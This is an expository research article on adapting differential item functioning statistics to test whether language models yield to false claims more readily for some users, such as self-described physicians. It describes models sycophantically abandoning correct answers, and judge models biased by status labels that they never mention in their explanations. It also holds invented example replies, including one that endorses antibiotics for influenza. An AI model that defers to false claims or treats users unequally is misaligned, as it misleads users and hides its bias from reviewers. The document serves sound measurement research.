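# Detecting whether language models defer differently to different kinds of users

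## The question and the ideas needed to test it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes drop a correct answer because a user contradicts them. They may do so more readily depending on the expertise, identity or rank that the user signals. For decades, school testers have faced a similar problem in finding exam questions on which equally able students from different groups perform differently. Their statistical methods can also be used to look for unequal deference in a model.

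Suppose a model correctly tells a user that antibiotics do not cure influenza. The user objects, beginning with "I read online that", and asks whether the model is sure. The model keeps to its answer. In a second conversation, the user makes the same objection but begins with "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", and the model apologises and reverses itself. The claim about antibiotics is only an illustration, but *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) used both openings in a medical experiment.

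That single pair of replies would show very little. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a firm reply on one run and a retraction on the next. The two openings also differ in more than the user's job, since one passes on hearsay and the other asserts a fact. If the gap persisted across many repetitions and several rewordings, it would show that the model gives a claim more weight when a medical title comes with it, but not whether this happens on medical questions generally or only on some of them. The gap alone would not be a fault, because a physician's word on influenza is, on average, better evidence than something a stranger read online. In this example, though, the claim is wrong in both conversations and the model had already given the right answer.

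### Yielding, sycophancy and user cues

A model yields, or defers, when it adopts or endorses a user's claim that contradicts the answer it gives without that claim. The yield rate is the share of trials in which the model yields to a wrong claim. Neither term implies that yielding is bad.

Sycophancy is deference or approval beyond what the evidence justifies. Researchers use the word loosely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found it applied to agreement with false claims, excessive praise and the withholding of corrective feedback. For factual questions, the most useful account is probably the one in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which treats deference as one case of how models routinely revise their replies as new information enters the conversation. A model should change its answer when a user points out a real mistake, but it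 fails when it gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants. The same paper reports that when a prompt contains both a user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often side with the source. Apparent reliability therefore seems to affect what models accept, and a user's credentials could plausibly have a similar effect.

Tone is separate from deference. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would judge to be poor. A reply can acknowledge the poem's appeal without yielding, as long as it still calls the poem flawed. When they had a model rewrite blunt human comments in a more receptive style, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored higher on common measures of "social" sycophancy. On such a measure, a model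 that is only more courteous to physicians could appear to defer to them.

A user cue is anything in the prompt or its context that signals who the user is. A stated job is the plainest kind, but the cue need not appear in the user's message at all. Many recent models remember details of past conversations or store user profiles, as Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, reports. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) imitates this by placing a one-paragraph description of the user in the system prompt, the background instructions that accompany a conversation. It then compares the replies with those to the same question without a description, and with a description of somebody else. Style of writing can carry identity too. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that identity markers in users' language changed models' output,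 including the salaries they recommended to job applicants. (One paper, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), uses "user cue" for the belief that a user expresses. In the sense used from here on, the belief is part of the question put to the model, and the cue concerns only the person.)

Training probably explains part of why models yield to users. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of replies, fit a reward model that predicts which reply people will prefer, and adjust the language model so that its replies score well. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this process trains the language model to agree. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Shapira and others that optimising for such a reward increases agreement whenever the reward favours agreeing with users over correcting them.

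Ignorance alone does not explain why models defer to users. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models complied in up to 100% of cases, even though they had the knowledge to recognise the requests as illogical. Changing the prompts and training the models further made rejection nearly perfect, which also suggests that the models already had the knowledge they needed.

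None of this explains why a model would defer more to one user than to another. That difference would require either that the people comparing replies favour deference to particular users or that the model learn from its training text that certain speakers are usually right, and both seem possible.

### Odds and odds ratios

The methods from school testing use odds rather than percentages. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). In an invented example, a model yields 10 times in 100 trials with a layperson cue and 20 times in 100 trials with a physician cue.

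- Odds under the layperson cue: 10/90 ≈ 0.11
- Odds under the physician cue: 20/80 = 0.25
- Odds ratio, physician to layperson: (20/80) ÷ (10/90) = 2.25

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the cues. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds, here about −2.20 and −1.39. They differ by 0.81, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio, 2.25, so a ratio of odds becomes a difference on the log-odds scale.

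Log-odds help because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. An odds ratio of 2.25 raises a yield rate of 10% to 20%, 50% to about 69%, and 1% to about 2.2%. These changes differ considerably in percentage points, but each is the same step of 0.81 on the log-odds scale. The model yields twice as often in the first case and less than 1.4 times as often in the second, so the ratio should not be read as "2.25 times as often".

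Test makers conventionally call a difference moderate once the odds ratio reaches about 1.53. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) calculate in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* that this ratio separates a group with a 50% chance of answering correctly from one with a chance of about 39%. Ping and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 2.62 between self-described physicians and laypeople who challenged an answer, which would raise a yield rate of 10% to about 23%. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), by contrast, found that a user's claimed level of expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points within any one model.

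Both results are averages over many questions, so opposite effects could cancel out. If a cue made a model yield more on half of the questions and less on the other half, the overall gap could be near zero. Finding such a pattern requires comparing results question by question.

### Where differential item functioning comes from

Disputes over fairness led test makers to compare groups question by question. In 1984 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest test maker in the United States, settled a lawsuit over the Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black individuals had argued that the exam discriminated against Black candidates. ETS agreed to build new versions, where possible, from questions that at least 40% of each group answered correctly and on which Black and white candidates' rates of correct answers differed by less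 than 15 percentage points (Toch, 1984, *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*).

Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who helped shape the settlement, defended the rule by arguing that when two questions have the same content and difficulty, nobody has a good reason to choose the one with the larger gap. The general counsel of ETS replied that inferring bias from unequal performance was "an unwarranted inferential leap".

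An invented example shows why the objection matters. Suppose that in either group, well-prepared candidates answer a question correctly 80% of the time and poorly prepared ones 40% of the time. In the first group 70 out of 100 candidates are well prepared, and in the second only 30 are. The first group then scores 68% on the question and the second 52%. The question fails the Golden Rule standard because of this 16-point gap, even though it treats equally prepared people alike. The difference in preparation may well be unjust, but it is not a defect of the question. The rule can also miss an unfair question, because one that is unfair to the better-prepared group may show hardly any raw gap.

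Test makers needed a way to distinguish a real difference in ability from a question that treats equally able people differently. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, described this as the need to "compare the comparable". Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, had already shown how to make the comparison with a technique from medical statistics. Earlier work used the term "item bias", where an item is a single test question. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, writes that the politics of the subject encouraged a more neutral name, differential item functioning (DIF).

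Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference in how groups respond to an item that remains after the groups are matched on the trait being measured. The focal group is the group under study, and the reference group is the one it is compared with. The overall difference is the gap between the groups before matching. Psychometricians, the specialists in mental measurement, often call this gap "impact", as the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* does, but Zumbo reserves "item impact" for DIF that reflects a true difference in the ability of interest.

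The classic example is a mathematics item that demands advanced reading, which can put second-language learners at a disadvantage against classmates who are no better at mathematics (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*). Martiniello (2009), in *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners*, found this pattern in a state test for fourth-graders. The more complex an item's non-mathematical language, the harder the item was for English learners relative to other pupils of equal mathematical proficiency. Diagrams that helped pupils make sense of the text weakened the effect, which fits the idea that reading was the obstacle.

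A difference that remains after matching does not prove unfairness. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, imagines a nursing licensing test on which women find a question about breast cancer easier than equally knowledgeable men do. The question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might be unfair on a general-knowledge test. People can use the statistic to find items to examine, but they have to judge what caused the difference and whether the item suits the test's purpose.

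### From a school test to a deference experiment

The parts of a school test have counterparts in an experiment on deference.

| School test | Deference experiment |
|---|---|
| One candidate's attempt at a question | One trial: a model's reply to one user's claim |
| Item: a test question | Item: a question paired with one claim that the user asserts about it |
| Correct or incorrect answer | The model yields or holds to its answer |
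| Reference and focal groups of candidates | Two sets of trials with different user cues |
| Trait: ability in the subject | Trait: readiness to yield |
| Matching variable: usually the test score | Matching variable: a measure of readiness to yield, such as the yield rate without any cue |
| Overall difference in scores | Overall difference in yield rates across all items |
| DIF: unequal results at equal ability | DIF: unequal yielding on an item after matching |
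| Reviewers judge whether the item is fair | Reviewers judge whether the extra deference is warranted |

A higher score means the model yields to false claims more often, so, unlike on a school test, a higher score is worse. The group with the higher odds of yielding therefore receives worse answers. Each item also needs a well-established right answer. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends starting from an answerable factual question and only then adding disagreement, authority or insistence, because otherwise a change of answer might reflect only doubt.

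Zumbo points out that nearly all DIF studies are observational, because candidates' group membership comes with other differences and researchers cannot reassign it. The experiment has an advantage over a school test here because a user cue is a piece of text. A researcher can attach either cue to the same claim and give both versions to the same model, so a difference in yielding cannot come from differences between candidates. This also makes the choice of matching variable less obvious than in a school test, where the total score is usually available.

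The adaptation combines established parts. No published study appears to apply DIF methods to the identity of a model's user, though several come close. Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students with six chatbots on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied DIF to a benchmark of harmful requests, with models grouped by developer and by whether their weights are open. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) is the closest in structure, because its groups are languages and so the text given to the model changes between groups. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, an average of 48.3% of the tested items showed significant DIF relative to English. None of these studies varies who is asking. Ping and colleagues do, but they estimate a single odds ratio for each role across all 500 of their medical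 questions, which cannot show which questions the physician's title affects.

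## Building the trials: claims, user cues and scoring

To find out which questions a user cue affects, a researcher needs trials that differ only in the cue. Each trial starts from a question with a known answer. The researcher records the model's answer without any pressure, adds a user's claim, varies the words that signal who the user is, and scores the reply. A mistake at any step can create a difference in scores between users that deference didn't cause, or hide a real difference in deference.

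### Questions and claims

Questions with short, undisputed answers work best. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how the phrasing of a user's claim affects 14 models. They kept only questions that a model can answer in a word or phrase, without outside context or multi-step reasoning, which lets a program score the replies by matching text.

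The false claims need as much checking as the questions. Ping and colleagues had a language model write a plausible false claim for each of their 500 medical questions, and a licensed physician reviewed them. The researchers replaced seven questions, in one case because the supposedly false claim, that red meat is a dietary source of iron, was true.

Some claims are only partly wrong. When Seo and colleagues asked what sort of creature the water moccasin is and suggested a wrong answer, 84% of responses switched from right to wrong. They noticed that the suggested answer to such questions sometimes named a broader or narrower category than the expected answer, such as "reptile" instead of "snake". A model that accepts "reptile" has hardly deferred to a falsehood. An item like that would have a high yield rate under every cue, so it would reveal little about any of them.

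### Recording the answer before the cue appears

A user can make the claim in the first message, together with the question, or as a challenge after the model has answered. Ping and colleagues tested both versions and found that models endorsed the false claim in 2.53% of first-message trials and 6.99% of follow-up challenges. They note that the two versions "measure different events", since the model reverses an earlier answer only in the follow-up. Fabricated sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% in first messages but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% in follow-ups. Results from the two designs therefore should not be pooled, and a cue that matters in one may not matter in the other.

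A first-message design still needs a baseline, because an answer that matches the user's false claim may be a mistake the model would have made anyway. To get this baseline, Seo and colleagues also asked the model each question without the claim.

The user cue should appear only after the model has given its baseline answer. If a profile stating the user's job is in the system prompt from the start, for example, it may change how often the model's first answer is correct. A researcher who keeps only the trials with correct first answers would then have different sets of trials for different users.

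In an invented example, a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. The model gets every easy question right and yields on 5% of them when challenged. It yields on 40% of the hard questions it gets right. Both rates are the same whether the user's profile describes a physician or a layperson. But the model gives the physician more technical answers and gets 30 hard questions right, compared with 10 for the layperson.

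| | Layperson profile | Physician profile |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions kept | 60 | 60 |
| Hard questions kept | 10 | 30 |
| Yields on easy questions | 3 | 3 |
| Yields on hard questions | 4 | 12 |
| Yield rate | 7/70 = 10% | 15/90 ≈ 17% |

The odds ratio is (15/75) ÷ (7/63) = 1.8, which test makers would call a moderate difference, even though the profile has no effect on how the model responds to a challenge.

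A similar error occurred in a real audit. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether models judge job, loan and medical triage applications differently when only the applicant's name changes. In a side experiment on reworded instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the schedule had assigned Black and White names to different applications, and those with Black names were already weaker. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

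The simplest protection is to obtain one baseline answer from the bare question and reuse it under every cue. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* does roughly this. It inserts the model's answer to the neutral question into a conversation as the assistant's previous reply, then adds a follow-up that begins "Are you sure?" If the physician and the layperson challenge the same recorded answer, their conversations are identical until the cue appears. A stored profile can go into the system prompt when the answer is replayed, but this is slightly artificial because the model might have worded its answer differently if the profile had been there from the start.

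### Right claims beside wrong ones

A model that rejected every challenge would have a yield rate of zero but would be useless to anyone who had spotted a real mistake. Seo and colleagues therefore gave models both correct and incorrect claims, and separated the results by whether the baseline answer was right. Averaged over nine topics, models gave up a right answer in 19.5% of cases when the user suggested a wrong one, and corrected a wrong answer in 52.8% of cases when the user suggested the right one.

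Trials that compare users especially need correct claims as well as wrong ones. If a physician's title makes a model more likely to accept both right and wrong claims, the model is giving physicians' statements more weight. If the title raises acceptance of right claims only, it may be prompting the model to check its answer more carefully. A test with only wrong claims would also make a model that ignores laypeople look better than it is, because the test would show fewer false endorsements for laypeople and miss the valid corrections the model dismissed.

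*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that testing only one side of a claim can mislead, though its evidence comes from one small model. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies and disagreed about as often when the user said the reverse, so it had a stable preference for books. The first result alone would have looked like sycophancy. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took. When Buchan altered the model's internal activity to reduce agreement, its agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%, which a test using only false statements would have missed.

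A user's correct claim can test whether a model corrects itself only on questions the model first gets wrong, and an easy question set has few of those. The models in the medical experiment answered 90% of first questions correctly. A set meant for both purposes needs a good share of harder questions.

### Ways of signalling who the user is

Every method of signalling identity changes something else as well.

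| User cue | What may change along with identity |
|---|---|
| Role prefix ("As a nurse, …") | The source and certainty of the claim |
| Biography | Length of the prompt, and details such as age or income |
| Name | Impressions of race, gender and social class together |
| Writing style or dialect | Clarity, formality and possibly the meaning of the claim |
| Stored profile | How prominent the identity is, and whether it seems relevant to the question |
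| Past conversations | The topics discussed and the model's own earlier replies |

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six cues for ten personas and found that the apparent differences between personas varied with the cue. Its most realistic cue, a conversation history written by a real person, led to different conclusions than names or explicit statements of identity did. The paper suggests that very explicit cues may overstate how much models adapt to users in practice. This concern applies to role prefixes, which are about as explicit as cues can be.

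Some of these problems have partial remedies. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) presents both names and explicit descriptions as entries in the model's stored memory, so that their format and position stay the same. To vary dialect, it uses a language model to translate prompts from Standard American English into African American Vernacular English. In a deference experiment, someone fluent in both would have to check that each translated claim keeps its meaning, because otherwise the two groups would be compared on different claims.

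It also helps to include a cue that should not matter, such as a hobby. If mentioning a love of gardening shifts the yield rate as much as mentioning a medical degree, the model is probably responding to any personal detail.

### Separating role, source and certainty

Ping and colleagues used the opening "I read online that" for laypeople and "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that" for physicians. These openings differ in source and certainty as well as in role, and the layperson's role is only implied, since physicians read things online too. The prefixes for nurses and medical students refer to clinical experience and coursework, so each role in the experiment is paired with a different source. The odds ratio of 2.62 between physicians and laypeople is a sound estimate of the difference between these two phrases, but there is no way to tell how much of that difference is due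 to the professional title.

Certainty probably has an effect of its own. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 40 debatable questions in ten other ways, including as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe…") and convictions ("I am convinced…"). Two judge models scored three models' replies for sycophancy. On the scale of the study's statistical model, the estimates were −0.14 for plain statements, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions. First-person wording also scored higher than wording about "the user" (0.88 against 0.66).

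They read this as a steady rise with the user's certainty, but most of the rise occurs between plain statements and beliefs. "Al dente pasta is preferable" sounds at least as certain as "I believe that al dente pasta is preferable", so that step may reflect the user's personal involvement instead. The step from belief to conviction isolates certainty better, and the rise there is small. These questions also had no right answer, and the score included flattery.

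The factual evidence is stronger. Seo and colleagues compared "I am very sure that the answer is X" with "I am not very sure that the answer is X", and found that certainty was among the three most influential features of a claim. The unsure version was the least persuasive of 21 phrasings, whether the claim was right or wrong. The claim's source, such as a friend, an expert or an article, also mattered, but changing only the user's stated expertise moved accuracy by at most 0.02. They varied one feature at a time, so they could not test whether certainty has more influence when an expert expresses it.

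A crossed design can separate the three. It uses one template, "I work as [role]. I read [source] that [claim]. I am [certainty] that this is right", and fills each gap in two ways.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Role | an accountant | a physician |
| Source | on a website | in a medical textbook |
| Certainty | not sure | certain |

This gives eight prefixes. To estimate the role's effect, the researcher compares the physician with the accountant four times, once for each pairing of source and certainty, and averages the differences in log-odds. The same trials can be used to estimate the effects of source and certainty. If the four comparisons differ greatly, the role's effect depends on how the claim is presented, and the average alone would be misleading.

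The original pair of phrases differs in role, source and certainty all at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these had odds ratios of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.56. If they acted independently, the combined odds ratio would be about 2.62. Readers would naturally attribute this effect to the role, which would contribute the least to it.

Not every source can be crossed with every role. "I have seen this in my own patients" makes sense from a physician but not from an accountant, so first-hand clinical experience can only be compared among clinicians. A further condition could replace identity with a statement of how often the source answers comparable questions correctly, which *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* includes in some prompts. This would show how far a model defers to a known level of reliability, a useful benchmark for how far it defers to a title.

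The wording around the prefix can also affect the results. In the medical experiment, the user who cited nothing began with "I don't think that's right", while the user who cited several sources began with "I have to strongly disagree". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of a firmer objection, although the comparison between roles is unaffected because every role used every version. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of sycophancy around African-language content, calls prompt wording "part of the experimental design, not a cosmetic choice". Trials therefore need several paraphrases of each prefix, each run repeatedly.

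### Deciding what counts as yielding

Some replies to a challenge fall between holding firm and retracting. The invented replies below respond to a physician who claims that antibiotics cure influenza.

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "No, antibiotics do not act on viruses." | Holds |
| "I can see why you would think so, but antibiotics do not act on viruses." | Holds, receptive |
| "You clearly know this field well, but antibiotics do not act on viruses." | Holds, with praise |
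| "Antibiotics generally do not help, though some cases may differ." | Holds, hedged |
| "You may be right. I am no longer sure." | Withdraws its answer |
| "You are right, and I apologise. Antibiotics do cure influenza." | Yields |

When a model withdraws a correct answer without adopting the user's claim, the reply does not meet the definition of yielding, but the user still loses the correct answer. In the medical experiment, the judge's instructions were to count a reply as sycophantic if it endorsed the claim or "substantially walks back" the correct position, and to ignore softer tone and added caveats. Scoring withdrawal separately lets a researcher report results with and without counting it as yielding.

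Tone needs its own score. Isley and colleagues added up four common indicators of social sycophancy: positivity, validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Among replies that told users they were in the wrong, this total correlated at 0.64 with receptiveness, meaning language that shows willingness to engage with the other person's view. Receptiveness is not a fault, since people rated human-written comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after a model had made the comments more receptive.

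*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate these qualities. It uses ratings from 877 people to derive three related components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Only uncritical agreement is close to yielding. If replies to physicians scored higher on obsequiousness but not on uncritical agreement, the model would be more polite to physicians but give them the same facts.

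A model's answer can also conflict with its explanation. *BiAxisBias* (2026) scored both for bias, and the scores differed in 34.2% of 7,959 responses, usually because the selected answer counted as biased and the explanation did not. A model might likewise choose the user's option while explaining the correct fact, so it helps to ask for a final answer and score the explanation separately.

### Scoring by a judge model

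Text matching works for one-word answers. Longer replies have to be read, usually by another language model when there are hundreds of thousands of trials. Ping and colleagues used one judge model throughout and compared its verdicts with those of two people, one of them a physician, on about 480 replies. Agreement was 0.866 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That is a strong result, but the judge may still have missed many yields. The sample was about half yields and half firm replies, so a kappa of 0.866 means agreement on roughly 93% of replies. In the follow-up trials as a whole, only 7% of replies counted as yields. If the judge's errors were spread evenly over its verdicts, about 7% of the replies it judged firm would really be yields, which is nearly as many yields as it found.

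Judges also differ in severity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of judge model was the main source of differences in ratings. Dubois and colleagues used two judges, one of which gave much higher sycophancy scores than the other. This gap was far larger than the one between beliefs and convictions. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, report that model raters ranked five levels of validation in the same order as people but used the scale differently. A judge's ranking of replies is therefore more trustworthy than any absolute rate based on its scores.

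A judge that is equally strict with every user does limited harm to a comparison, and random scoring errors mostly make a real difference look smaller. Errors that depend on the user cue are much worse. Suppose a model yields in 26 of 100 physician trials and 20 of 100 layperson trials. If the judge doesn't count six of the physician yields because the physician sounded credible, it will report no difference.

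This risk is realistic. The judge in the medical experiment received the user's full challenge, including the role prefix, and was also one of the five models under test. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six judge models chose the better of two texts, each with an invented label describing who had written it. Swapping the labels "educated" and "uneducated" on pairs of stories changed one judge's rate of choosing the first story by 74 percentage points and another's by 8. The judges rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations. Gender and ethnicity labels had small and inconsistent effects. This evidence is indirect because the labels described the author of the text being judged, not a user arguing with a model, but they are the kind of status cue that a deference experiment varies.

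The remedy is to hide the cue from the judge, which needs only the question, the correct answer, the claim in neutral words and the model's reply. Phrases in the reply that reveal the cue, such as "as a physician, you will know", must also be removed. A researcher can then test whether the judge is still sensitive to the cue by attaching each cue in turn to the same reply and counting how often the verdict changes. Human raters should not see the cue either. Their agreement with the judge should be reported separately for each cue, because high overall agreement can hide a judge that scores replies to laypeople reliably but replies to physicians too leniently.

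### One user at a time or several side by side

The task format can affect the result even when the cues and scoring are sound. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for financial help, with names that signalled race and gender. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side.

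Vohra and Ravikiran used 40,726 requests to five models to test whether this reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They did not find it, as none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, they allowed ties in the rankings, and they suggest that part of the original reversal may have come from forcing models to rank equal claims. When they reran Lukk's materials, the effects were in the original directions but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The reversal may therefore be specific to requests for aid, or to the way Lukk presented them.

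Both studies give reasons to show a model only one user at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four applications that differed only in the names, or only in a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, but they never did so after seeing a single application. Lukk had models divide $10,000 among claimants, and the gap between racial groups was $36 when the comparison was obvious and $121 when the requests varied in other ways too. Putting a physician's claim beside a layperson's identical one in the same prompt would probably lead the model to treat them equally, even if it defers differently to them in ordinary conversations.

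Being listed first also raised a candidate 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group. A deference experiment with lettered answers should therefore put the user's claim in each position equally often under every cue.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by planting disparities of known size in the data. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. A deference experiment can use the same check by replacing a known number of firm replies under one cue with yielding ones before the judge sees them. If the analysis does not recover the added difference, then finding no difference in the real data is only weak evidence that none exists.

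## What must be held equal before users are compared

School testers usually compare candidates who have the same total score. The direct equivalent in a deference experiment is to compare sets of replies in which the model yields the same number of times. This would hide the plainest kind of unequal deference. A model that yields more readily to physicians on every claim has a higher total with physicians, and matching on the total removes that difference.

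In a hypothetical example, a test has ten equally persuasive false claims, and a model replies to each one independently in every run. The model yields to each claim 30% of the time when the user is a layperson and 50% of the time when the user is a physician, so it yields an average of three times per run with laypeople and five times with physicians.

In runs with exactly four yields, those yields can fall on the ten claims in 210 ways. Because the claims are interchangeable, all 210 are equally likely, whether the underlying rate is 30% or 50%. Any given claim is among the four in 84 of the 210, or 40%. Every claim thus has a yield rate of 40% with both kinds of user, so the odds ratio is 1 and the analysis detects no difference. It detects none at any other total either. The preference shows only in the totals, with five or more yields in 62% of physician runs and 15% of layperson runs.

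This happens even if some claims are more persuasive than others, as long as the physician's title raises the log-odds of yielding by the same amount on each claim. This follows from a property of the Rasch model, a standard model of test responses. *Differential Item Functioning*, a 2026 review by Wallin and Huang, notes that if no item has DIF under this model, the results at a given total score do not depend on how the groups differ in the trait.

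Humphry and Montuoro (2021) draw the same conclusion about school tests in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*. If all the questions on a mathematics test demanded too much vocabulary, pupils with a small vocabulary would simply appear worse at mathematics. They suggest this may be why Drasgow (1987) found no test-wide bias in the ACT's English and mathematics tests. Several readers of Drasgow's draft had already suspected that the method would always give that result.

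*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found that closed language models had a mean score of 0.776 on a benchmark of harmful requests, while open ones had a mean of 0.507. After matching models on their estimated tendency to refuse, the researchers flagged none of the 398 items as differing between the two groups. With only 81 models and a strict cutoff, they could have missed real differences on single items. But matching would hide a gap that ran evenly through the benchmark, however many models they tested.

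### When one claim differs from the rest

Matching on the total does work when a cue affects one claim unusually. The table extends the invented example. Each cell gives the yield rate with laypeople, then with physicians.

| Effect of the physician's title | Claim 10, all runs | Claim 10, runs with four yields | Each other claim, runs with four yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises yielding on all ten claims | 30%, 50% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% |
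| Raises yielding on claim 10 only | 30%, 50% | 40%, 61% | 40%, 38% |
| Raises yielding on every claim except 10 | 30%, 30% | 40%, 22% | 40%, 42% |

When the title affects only claim 10, the odds ratio for that claim among runs with four yields is 2.33. The analysis flags the claim because this is well above the 1.53 that test makers call moderate. When the title affects every claim except claim 10, the analysis flags claim 10 again, this time as one on which the model yields less to physicians. The second flag means only that physicians gain less from the title on claim 10, where it has no effect, than on the other claims.

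The other nine claims also move slightly in the opposite direction from claim 10. Among runs with four yields, the yield rates of the ten claims must add up to four, so a higher rate on one claim forces lower rates on the others. Hagquist and Andrich (2017), in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, call this effect "artificial DIF". In their Swedish survey of health complaints, boys at first seemed to report more backache and trouble sleeping than girls with the same total. After Hagquist and Andrich dealt with the items on which girls scored higher, one at a time, these differences disappeared and a real difference in irritability, which the first analysis had missed, emerged.

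The usual remedy is to remove suspect items from the matching total and repeat the analysis. In *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) tested this remedy in simulations and found that, contrary to a common assumption, it does not always make results more accurate.

The total used to match runs should normally include the claim under test. Suppose the physician's title makes the model yield more often on all ten claims. If a researcher matches runs on only the other nine, the model still yields on the omitted claim in 30% of runs with laypeople and 50% with physicians, so each claim would look exceptional when it was tested. SIBTEST, another DIF method, does leave out the studied item, but Cichrová and colleagues describe an added correction for groups that differ in the trait.

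### Two questions that need different comparisons

Researchers can test whether a model yields more to one group of users overall, or on which claims the gap between groups is unusually large or small. To answer the overall question, they must hold equal only things that the cue signaling a user's group cannot change. They cannot hold the total number of yields equal, because the cue affects that total.

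The claim is the simplest thing to hold equal. If both users make the same ten claims, the researcher can compare how often the model yields to each user on each claim, then combine the differences. In the invented example, the model yields to one user 30% of the time and to the other 50% of the time on every claim, which shows a clear preference for the second.

Sometimes the two cues cannot appear with the same claims, as when a researcher analyses records of real conversations. The researcher can then match claims by their baseline yield rate, which is how often the model yields on a claim when the user gives no cue. The trials without a user description in *From Preference Data to Personalization* could supply such a baseline. Physicians' and laypeople's claims with similar baseline rates can be compared fairly if they do not differ in other ways that matter, such as subject. Similarly,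 for studies of how pupils change, *New iterative algorithms for estimation of item functioning* (2023) lists a score from an earlier test as a possible matching variable.

A researcher can also hold equal the model's confidence before any pressure, estimated as the share of repeated neutral trials in which it gives the same answer. Confidence adds information to the baseline yield rate because two claims can have the same rate for different reasons. The model may hardly know the answer to one, while the other may involve a common misconception. Both measures have to come from trials without a cue, and preferably from different trials than those in the comparison, so that a chance run of yields does not affect both the baseline and the comparison.

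To find exceptional claims, the researcher matches users on how much the model yields to them in total, leaving other suspect claims out of the total. A flagged claim is one on which the user's title matters more or less than usual. Finding no flags doesn't show whether the model favours physicians, so a report that gives only this result could make a heavily biased model look fair.

Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) answer both questions with one model in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*. They pooled 24 randomised trials of antidepressants, with 5,313 patients rated on a 17-item depression scale. Their model splits the drug's effect on each symptom into an average effect and that symptom's deviation from the average. The deviations are equivalent to uniform differential item functioning (DIF) caused by the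 treatment. The drugs reduced depression on average, but the standard deviation of the effects across symptoms was nearly as large as the average effect, mainly because the drugs did more for the symptoms in a six-item subscale.

A user cue fits the same scheme, with the cue as the treatment and the claims as symptoms. If the physician's title raises the log-odds of yielding by 0.85 on all ten claims, the average effect is 0.85 and every deviation is zero. If it has that effect on claim 10 alone, the average is 0.085 and claim 10 deviates from it by 0.76. In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues found that ignoring such variation can make the standard error of the average effect as much as 50% too small. An experiment with a few dozen claims could therefore make its overall result seem much more certain to hold for other claims than it is.

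Another question is whether the gap between users is larger on one kind of claim. Humphry and Montuoro suggest estimating each person's ability from a whole test, then checking whether groups do better or worse than expected on part of it. On their reasoning test, girls averaged higher on the verbal questions and boys on the nonverbal ones. A deference experiment could likewise check whether a model defers to physicians more on medical claims than its overall deference to them across subjects would predict. This check shows only a relative difference, so it has to accompany the direct comparison.

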